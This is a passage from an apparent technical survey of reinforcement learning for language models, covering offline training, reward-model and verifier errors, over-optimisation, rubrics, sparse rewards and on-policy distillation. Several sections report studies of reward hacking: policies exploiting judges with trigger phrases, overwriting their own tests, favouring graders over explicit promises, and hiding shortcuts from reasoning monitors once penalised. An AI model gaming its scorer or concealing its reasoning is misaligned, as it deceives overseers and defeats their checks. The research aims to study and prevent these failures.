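Offline training can take much less compute, because developers generate the responses once and reuse them in every later run. In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each training problem and trained on them with an offline method called FPA. On two H200 GPUs, FPA reached about 73% on Math500 in three hours, including one hour of generation. DAPO, an online variant of GRPO, took about 17 hours to reach a similar score.

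FPA addresses a problem that is common in long solutions. Right and wrong attempts share many steps, so penalising a wrong one also makes useful steps less likely. A simpler offline method weights each response by its current probability, which weakens the penalty only after that probability has fallen. FPA instead estimates where the probability is heading:

$$\hat{\pi} \propto \pi_\theta^{\,1+\lambda}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-\lambda}$$

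Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and training has lowered the probability of the token that appears in a wrong solution from 80% to 60%. With λ = 2, FPA estimates that token's probability at 17%, so it weakens its updates much earlier. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.8% on Math500 before training, 69.4% after offline DPO and 74.5% after FPA. An instruction-tuned Llama model gained much less, with its average over seven mathematics benchmarks rising from 29.6% to 30.9%.

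Oh and colleagues found that updates from good and bad responses conflicted far less in helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues than in mathematics. By that measure, stored data should be safer for training tone or refusals. But in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline training fell furthest behind on open-ended instructions, so conflict between updates can't be the only reason stored data fails.

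Fresh sampling can also reduce variety. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the model's next-token choices became much less varied under every method except offline DPO, although the offline measurement used old responses and could have missed a decline. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified case that sampling noise alone can cause this loss of variety. If a model uses two equally good phrasings equally often, a batch of eight may contain five of one and three of the other. Training on that batch makes the model slightly more likely to use the first phrasing, and the next batch comes from the updated model, so the imbalance can grow.

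Sometimes developers can't get fresh feedback no matter how much they spend. They shouldn't let a half-trained model answer people in a mental health crisis just to see how they react, or let an agent experiment with real payments. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down records cover only the replies that users received. Retraining on each month's records is a form of iterative training with a very long delay.

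Even then, the model can write fresh responses that no user sees. HyPO's KL penalty needs only these unlabelled responses. Developers can also train a reward model on the records to score new responses, though its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the recorded replies. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model's accuracy declined in this way during online training.

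If developers can use only stored pairs, it helps to have the starting model write the responses, or to first fine-tune that model on good responses from the dataset, as in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment. They should also stop training early. When Kim and colleagues trained a summarisation model for five passes over responses it had written at the start, it stopped improving after the first pass and then got worse.

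## Errors in reward models, checkers and rubrics

Fresh responses help only if something can score them, and every scorer makes mistakes. Developers mainly use three kinds: a reward model trained on preferences, a verifier that compares an answer with a key or runs a program's tests, and a language model judge that grades responses against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts, and the same split works for the other scorers:

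$$\text{score}(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Here *r*_true is the quality the developers care about, *B* is a bias that depends on features of the response, such as length or flattery, and ε is random noise. Noise averages out over many rollouts, but bias doesn't. In these terms, reward hacking is growth in the average bias during training.

No choice of baseline stops the policy from learning a judge's bias toward some responses. If a judge adds 0.2 to every response's score, the group mean rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. If it adds 0.2 only to long responses, their advantages rise relative to those of short responses in the same group, and the policy learns to write at length. A critic doesn't remove the bias either, because it learns to predict the biased score.

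### Training a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of a score for every possible next token. Developers train it on preference pairs by maximising the Bradley–Terry probability of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen reply one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen reply one point below.

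The reward model's loss depends only on differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt, so training doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. A reward model might give two refusals of a dangerous request −2 and −1, and two jokes 4 and 5. A group mean or a good critic removes this offset. REINFORCE++ subtracts the batch mean, which is 1.5 here, so it would discourage even the better refusal and encourage even the worse joke. These errors cancel on average, but they add noise, which is a reason to prefer a prompt-specific baseline with reward models.

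Bias is harder to deal with. The reward model picks up any feature that predicts the labels, and some of these features are predictive only within the range of the training data. If the longer of two ordinary replies is usually the more complete one, the reward model may learn that longer is better. It will then give high scores to padded replies unlike any the labellers saw.

### Over-optimisation

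Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy pursues such a score too far. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

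$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\mathrm{fit}} \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where α and β_fit are constants fitted to the data, and β_fit is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = exp(α/β_fit − 1). The whole gain is gone when *d* is *e* times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence. With α = 0.3 and β_fit = 0.1, for example, the gold score gains 0.74 at a KL divergence of 55 and is back where it started at 403.

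The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments found no equally clear law for the amount of preference data. A developer therefore can't calculate how many extra labels would move the peak to a given distance.

Over-optimisation also occurred with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. The flawed score is therefore the cause, although the method affects how quickly over-optimisation appears.

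DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss, and used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Win rates followed the same curve as under reinforcement learning. This curve fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

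Switching from PPO to DPO doesn't correct biased preference data. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, much as stopping early does, but it doesn't make the reward score more accurate. The training reward can keep rising after output quality has peaked, so developers need human comparisons or a separate judge at several points in training to decide when to stop.

### Random errors in a verifier

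Suppose a verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still earn more. In general, the gap is

$$J = 1 - \text{false-pass rate} - \text{false-failure rate}$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. With a gap of 0.7 and about the same amount of noise, a trainer needs roughly twice as many rollouts for an equally clear signal.

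Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what this does to GRPO in a simplified model without sampling noise, clipping or a KL penalty. If *p* is the share of wrong answers to a prompt, η the learning rate and σ(*p*) the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\; p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Training eliminates wrong answers if *J* is positive and makes them dominant if it is negative. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial errors, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

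Because this formula includes the standard deviation, random errors slow learning more on some prompts than on others. They make the rewards vary more, which weakens the boost that GRPO gives very easy and very hard prompts when it divides by the standard deviation. The table applies the formula to the example verifier, assuming large groups.

| Share of right answers | Advantage gap, perfect verifier | Advantage gap, noisy verifier | Signal left |
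|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% |

Without the division, 70% of the signal would remain in every row. False failures slow learning most late in training. In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*² if the verifier never fails a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if it sometimes does. With false failures, cutting the remaining errors tenfold therefore takes ten times as long, rather than about three times as long.

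Noise also creates updates from problems that the model can't solve. Given a group of eight wrong answers, a checker with a 10% false-pass rate will pass at least one 57% of the time. GRPO reinforces a lone pass strongly, and DAPO keeps the group because its rewards differ. These updates cancel over time if the errors are random.

A critic could help here if PPO's λ is below 1, because the critic learns from many rollouts and a single wrong verdict hardly changes its predictions. Direct evidence is scarce. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including one that trained models with PPO and reversed the rewards on a fixed share of questions. With 40% reversed, which makes *J* only 0.2, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on Math500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, even though *J* is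 0.4 there and the theory predicts only slower progress. Studies of GRPO used other tasks and kinds of noise, so comparing them with this study doesn't show whether the critic made a difference.

Even random rewards can appear to improve a model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which they raised a mathematics-trained Qwen model's Math500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether Qwen's gain from random rewards comes from clipping, which would make it partly an effect of the algorithm, or from test questions in its pretraining data. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so much of the evidence on noise tolerance comes from the model family whose results are hardest to interpret.

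With a KL penalty, random errors also change the final policy. The average noisy reward is a constant plus *J* times the true reward, so the best policy is the same as with clean rewards and a KL coefficient of β/*J* instead of β. If the reference model is right 10% of the time and β is 0.5, the best policy is right 45% of the time with a perfect verifier and 31% with the example verifier. More training doesn't close the gap, but lowering β to 0.35 does. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors in runs with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. Those runs lacked clipping, and restoring it recovered about six points in a short test.

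### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Errors are systematic if they depend on some feature of the response, and a policy can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which the verifier passed any response containing a trigger word. When the trigger was "python", the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean rewards. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger added and how often the starting model already produced it.

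An error rate measured before training may not reveal errors that a policy can learn to exploit. If a phrase that always passes appears in one wrong answer in a thousand, the false-pass rate is 0.1% and *J* is 0.999. Training can then put the phrase in every answer. The error rates below, all from Gupta and Joshi, would allow learning if the errors were random, but *J* doesn't show whether a policy can exploit them.

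| Scorer and material | False failures | False passes | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, Math500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model judge, Math500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM, test set with corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 |

Rule-based checkers that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, often because of notation or language. This is safer than accepting wrong answers, but it still influences the policy. One model learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected English. Rechecking rejected answers is a remedy that takes little extra compute. In one study, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecked only the rejected answers added 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per training step.

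Program tests more often err by accepting wrong code, because they cover only some inputs. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Even a formal proof can solve the wrong problem, because a proof checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

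Generic openings and single symbols made a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average. In one training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers, so a pilot run that ends before the collapse can look healthy.

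Group methods such as GRPO are particularly vulnerable to scorer errors when honest success is rare. If seven attempts at a hard problem fail and the eighth passes by exploiting the scorer, GRPO strongly reinforces that trick, and does so again each time it recurs. Corrections for known error rates don't address this, because researchers designed and tested them for errors that don't change in response to the policy. Repairing the scorer is a more direct fix. When researchers fine-tuned judges on the tokens that had fooled them, average false passes per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen earlier recurred. However, a new search still found tokens that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

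### The KL penalty with rules and with reward models

A reward model is most accurate on responses like those in its training data, so a KL penalty helps by keeping the policy near responses the model can score reliably. Liu and colleagues advise dropping the penalty for rule-based rewards, because the accuracy of a rule that compares two numbers doesn't depend on training data.

Long reasoning also makes the KL penalty large. If training shifts the token probabilities by an average KL divergence of 0.01 per token, a 5,000-token solution has a total divergence of 50. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.5, which is half the reward for a correct answer.

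By contrast, the penalty for a short trick is small. Suppose the starting model opens one response in 1,000 with a phrase that always makes the verifier pass the response. If training makes every response open this way, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the penalty at β = 0.01 is 0.07 points. The penalty for the legitimate change in reasoning is about seven times as large.

The penalty restrains tricks better on problems the model can already solve, because the best penalised policy keeps the starting model's odds between responses with equal rewards. If the starting model solves a problem honestly 30% of the time and uses the trick 0.1% of the time, that policy produces 300 honest solutions for every trick. If the starting model never solves the problem but still uses the trick 0.1% of the time, only the trick is rewarded, and even at β = 0.1 the best policy uses it 96% of the time. This fits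 a result in Gupta and Joshi's review, where policies that could overwrite their own tests did so most readily when rewards for honest solutions were scarce.

A reward described as a "verifier" may therefore still need the penalty, because papers also use the word for language model judges, whose accuracy can fall as the policy changes, just as a reward model's can. No exact rule exists for tone or refusals, so it makes sense to keep the penalty there but not to rely on it alone.

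### Rubrics

A rubric for replies to someone anxious about giving a talk might give credit for acknowledging the worry, suggesting a practice run and staying under 150 words. A judge marks each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria the reply meets or their weighted sum. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, which applied one fixed set of principles to every task. Newer rubrics are specific to each prompt.

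Rubric rewards can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria leave something out, and a better judge fixes only the first problem. Gupta and Joshi describe training on medical rubrics with a weak judge and a strong one. Under the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend under the strong judge, but the policy still learned to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers. Judges who compared whole responses without a rubric preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts.

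*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes rubrics harder to exploit by scoring the responses to each prompt on a random subset of the criteria. It trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, and used a stronger judge to check progress. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, raising the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on difficult health questions and 7% on research questions. All responses to a prompt share the same subset because GRPO compares them with each other, and different subsets would favor responses that happened to get easier criteria.

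GRPO magnifies tiny differences in reward because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and this becomes a problem once responses meet almost every criterion. If seven responses score 10 out of 10 and the eighth scores 9, GRPO penalises the eighth as heavily as if it had scored 0, though the missing point could easily be the judge's mistake. Partial credit for individual criteria doesn't prevent this. Developers can remove the division or end training once scores bunch near the top.

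Comparing responses can be more robust than scoring them separately. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. When the reward was a score for how concerning the findings were, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. With a pass-or-fail reward for identifying a planted behaviour, it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model. This was harder to exploit, but they also had to include harmless models to keep false accusations rare. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for a much larger Claude model, and the improvement came from changing the reward. This is one of the few results on a task close to alignment in the narrow sense.

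A stronger judge isn't a perfect check either. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them. The policies won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark. Developers need some human readers to evaluate a rubric-trained assistant, especially when its scores improve suddenly.

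### What training teaches besides the task

Models can also learn to think about the scorer. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on it, from reward hacking. A game-playing program that goes in circles to collect points hacks its reward without any concept of reward. A coding model that considers faking its test results, then decides against it because a grader would notice, is seeking reward but not hacking it.

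A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned them on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. The models then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

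A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little.

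These o3 results compare stages of a single run, so they can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the reward or the tasks. Another test in the same work suggests that the reward is responsible. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after training with verifiers and did not reproduce the effect. Training with verifiers therefore doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking, though nobody has established which difference between the runs explains the different results.

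Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) mathematically models the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Suppose 1,000 rollouts cover ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in about 100 rollouts, while working out what the grader rewards can earn it in all 1,000. The prediction concerns the mix of tasks and rewards, so switching between PPO and GRPO wouldn't obviously avoid the effect.

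Penalties can also teach models to hide what they are doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

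*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a comparison from the same report. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the reward caused the concealment. Any algorithm that raises the probability of better-scoring rollouts could have the same effect, so Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. When developers train for honesty, a penalty for admitting a fault can stop the model from admitting it without correcting the fault itself.

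## Sparse rewards

A model learns little from a reward it almost never receives, even if the reward is accurate. The problem is worst for group methods, because they learn only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Developers can sample more responses, make some of the reward easier to get, or train on a signal that covers every token.

### When every answer in a group fails

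In a group of eight wrong answers, every advantage is zero, whether the algorithm is GRPO, Dr. GRPO or RLOO. If the model answers correctly with probability *p*, a group of *G* answers contains at least one right and one wrong answer with probability

$$1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}$$

| Success rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
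| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

The formula gives the same result for *p* and 1 − *p*. A model that declines a dangerous request 99% of the time therefore also produces a mixed group of eight only 8% of the time. Its reward isn't sparse, but it rarely produces the failures it still has to learn from.

REINFORCE++ doesn't stall in this way, because its baseline comes from the whole batch. If 30% of the rollouts in the batch succeed, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.65, even in a group with no right ones. The update makes those answers less likely but gives no information about what to write instead. For a problem the model never solves, these updates average to zero and add only noise.

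PPO's critic can do better, because generalised advantage estimation builds each token's advantage from changes in the critic's prediction *V*:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^{l}\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.02 at the start of an answer and 0.10 after a useful step, but a mistake then leaves the answer with no reward. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, the useful step gets an advantage of +0.08 and the mistake gets −0.10, so PPO reinforces part of a failed attempt. With λ = 1, both advantages are negative. The critic can learn to assign a higher value after a useful step only from similar steps that led to success, so PPO also stalls when no attempt succeeds.

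PPO can fail even when the model has some successes to learn from. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with PPO on simulated cooking, science experiments and online shopping, where most actions earn no reward. In unseen environments, the model's success rate rose on cooking and shopping but fell from 31.8% to 20.0% on science.

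### Sampling until something succeeds

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards prompts whose answers all score the same and draws new ones until the batch is full. With 16 answers per prompt, four other changes to GRPO first raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, from 30% to 42%. Adding dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, though this gain may depend on the earlier changes.

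Another of these changes raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which lets rare tokens gain probability a little faster and is meant to keep the model's answers varied. If a model writes nearly the same answer every time, it either always solves a problem or never does, so all the answers in a group get the same reward.

Dynamic sampling doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed for each success on a hard problem. At a success rate of 1%, a trainer needs on average 13 groups of eight, or about 104 rollouts, to get one usable group. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO mostly drops such prompts and so concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. Reinforce-Ada gives hard prompts more samples instead. At a 1% success rate, the first success takes 100 attempts on average, so the number of rollouts per success is about the same, but the model gets to learn from the hard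 problem. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's sampling and gives extra weight to the rare correct answers on hard prompts.

*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARPO, an algorithm for agents that use tools. The paper reports that the entropy of an agent's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely, rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result. The rise was larger after web searches than after Python output. ARPO begins with a few complete rollouts and starts extra continuations wherever entropy has risen enough after a tool call. These continuations share the tokens before the branching point, so those tokens in effect receive the average of the continuations' advantages.

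Branching saves computation more than it improves the odds of any one attempt. Suppose a task has two equally long stages, each with a 10% chance of success. Eight separate rollouts have a 7.7% chance of at least one success. Two first stages with four continuations each have a 6.8% chance, slightly lower because the continuations share their early mistakes, but they use only as many tokens as five full rollouts. Three first stages with four continuations each have a 10% chance and use as many tokens as 7.5 rollouts. Dong and colleagues report that, across 13 benchmarks, ARPO outperformed methods that sample only complete rollouts and made half as many tool calls.

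### Partial credit and its risks

Partial credit gives failed attempts different scores. A travel plan that breaks one rule scores higher than one that breaks five, so GRPO can compare them even if neither is acceptable.

Partial credit works better when its source is accurate. Yao and colleagues had models judge their own actions after each episode. In the cooking game, the models rated checking the inventory as useful 81% of the time, and an agent trained on such ratings used 24% of its actions to check the inventory. To correct such ratings, they proposed MISE, which also rewards self-ratings that agree with the environment's score. Averaged over the three tasks, Llama's success rate in unseen environments was 23.1% before training, 22.3% with PPO alone, 27.4% with uncorrected self-ratings and 30.5% with MISE.

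### The TravelPlanner experiments

Wu and colleagues compared several of these remedies on TravelPlanner, starting each run from a model that had already learned from successful examples. They first trained with GRPO on 1,000 requests under four rewards:

- **Sum** adds the share of commonsense rules satisfied, the share of the user's constraints satisfied, a point for satisfying all the rules, a point for satisfying all the constraints, and a point for complete success.
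- **Macro** leaves out the two shares and keeps the three all-or-nothing points.
- **Success** gives a point only for complete success.
- **Curriculum** uses Sum for two passes through the data, Macro for two and Success for the last.

A plan that meets every constraint but breaks one of eight commonsense rules scores 2.875 out of 5 under Sum, 1 out of 3 under Macro and 0 under Success. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test requests. Its last column gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions, answered by searching Wikipedia.

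| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Factual questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Sum | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Macro | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Success | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Curriculum | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

All four rewards produced large gains, with gaps of at most 5.8 points between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that a purely sparse reward is suboptimal, but Success ranked second at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The supervised warm start probably explains why it did so well. If all requests were equally hard, 44% of the smallest model's groups and 83% of the largest model's would have contained both successes and failures from the first step. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about partial credit for a model that starts with no successes.

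Reward density alone doesn't explain how training on travel planning affected accuracy on factual questions. Under Sum, the densest reward, the largest model's score fell from 41.9% to 36.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to the dense reward causing overfitting to travel planning. But the score also fell, to 38.7%, under Success, the sparsest reward, and rose slightly under Macro. All four rewards raised the scores of the two smaller models.

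The choice of training requests made a much bigger difference. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on hard requests reached 25.9%, compared with 41.1% for medium requests, 45.3% for easy ones and 49.9% for a mixture. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result to how rarely the model succeeded on hard requests. The model trained on hard requests satisfied all the user's constraints almost as often as the one trained on the mixture (47.2% compared with 51.0%), but followed all the commonsense rules far less often (48.4% compared with 83.0%).

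Rarity may not be the only cause. These runs used the Curriculum reward, which gives partial credit for the first four of its five passes, so many failed attempts still received different scores. Training on hard requests was also unstable. The test set contains all three levels of difficulty, which favours the mixture.

Doubling the mixture to 2,000 requests without changing the number of updates raised success only from 49.9% to 50.8% and lowered accuracy on factual questions from 35.0% to 32.2%. Unreliable tools can also make success rarer. Random failures in up to 5% of tool calls during training hardly changed the results, but a 10% failure rate clearly worsened them. With about nine calls per attempt, that rate means roughly six in ten attempts hit at least one error.

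The last comparison was between algorithms:

| Algorithm | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | GPU hours, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.1% | 48.2% | 62.8% | 368 |
| DAPO | 36.9% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 390 |
| ARPO | 37.5% | 47.5% | 58.3% | 547 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need help with exploration and that larger ones do best with plain GRPO. This is plausible, since the smallest model succeeded least often at the start. But the two smaller models were trained with the Macro reward and the largest with Sum, so the difference may be due to the reward rather than model size.

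The DAPO runs also left out resampling, so discarded groups were not replaced. Because these runs had no KL penalty, a uniform group contributed nothing to the gradient, and discarding it could change only how the trainer averaged the loss over the remaining rollouts. That change seems unlikely to explain a lead of 6.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and a deficit of 4.4 points at 7 billion. Differences between random seeds could account for part of each.

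Wu and colleagues report one result for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. The limited number of test requests gives each success rate a standard error of about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. The 24-point gap between hard and mixed requests is probably real, but the rankings of rewards and algorithms are much less certain.

### On-policy distillation

A stronger model can provide feedback on an attempt even if the attempt fails. In on-policy distillation, the model in training, called the student, writes a response, and a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The student then learns to match the teacher by minimising the reverse KL divergence:

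$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

Here π_T is the teacher and *v* runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is "reverse" because it averages over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. The recipe in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses only the token that the student actually wrote and gives it the advantage

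$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is −2.08. If the student gives it 10% and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is +1.79. Because each token gets its own advantage, eight wrong answers still produce thousands of different advantages. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The words that began the wrong line of reasoning got the largest penalties, and the final answer got almost none because it followed from what came before.

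Distillation can also take far less computation than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen team, who started with a model that had been trained on a teacher's written solutions and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. From that starting point, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. These figures exclude the computation used to train the teacher. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using on-policy distillation or a close variant.

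The method needs a teacher that is better at the task than the student, so on its own it can't improve the strongest available model. The student gets feedback only on what it writes, so it must also sometimes write tokens that the teacher would choose. Thinking Machines Lab therefore fine-tunes the student on relevant examples first.

Without this preparation, distillation can do harm. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani et al., 2026) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter students with the same teacher. The student that had already learned to write long solutions improved. The other, an ordinary Qwen chat model, became substantially less accurate at mathematics within 100 steps, even though its distillation loss fell.

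Training on the teacher's probabilities made the chat model less likely to answer early. At points where it could either answer or keep reasoning, its probability of answering fell from 0.74 to 0.07, below the teacher's 0.30. But it had never learned to reason at length. By step 100, only 8% of its longer attempts from these points reached the right answer, compared with 60% when the teacher continued from the same text. The chat model's text became incoherent, and the teacher's predictions on such text were too uncertain to be much use.

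Agreement with the teacher is of little use once the text has stopped making sense, which qualifies Thinking Machines Lab's claim that reverse KL is "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour the teacher considers likely. When Hong and colleagues first trained the student on enough of the teacher's own solutions, on-policy distillation improved it further.

A stronger teacher doesn't always improve the student more. Hong and colleagues found that some larger teachers with higher benchmark scores barely improved a student, while teachers of the student's own size that had been trained with reinforcement learning produced large gains. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the larger teacher's corrections at different points partly cancelled each other out. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, distillation succeeds only if the models reason in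 compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student.

### Self-distillation from hints and written feedback

A model can act as its own teacher if it sees something that it didn't know when it wrote the response. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, ask a model for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*. It includes *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the same model computes new probabilities for the response it has already written, and those at the mistake fall. SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization) trains the model without the feedback to match the probabilities it gives with the feedback *f*:

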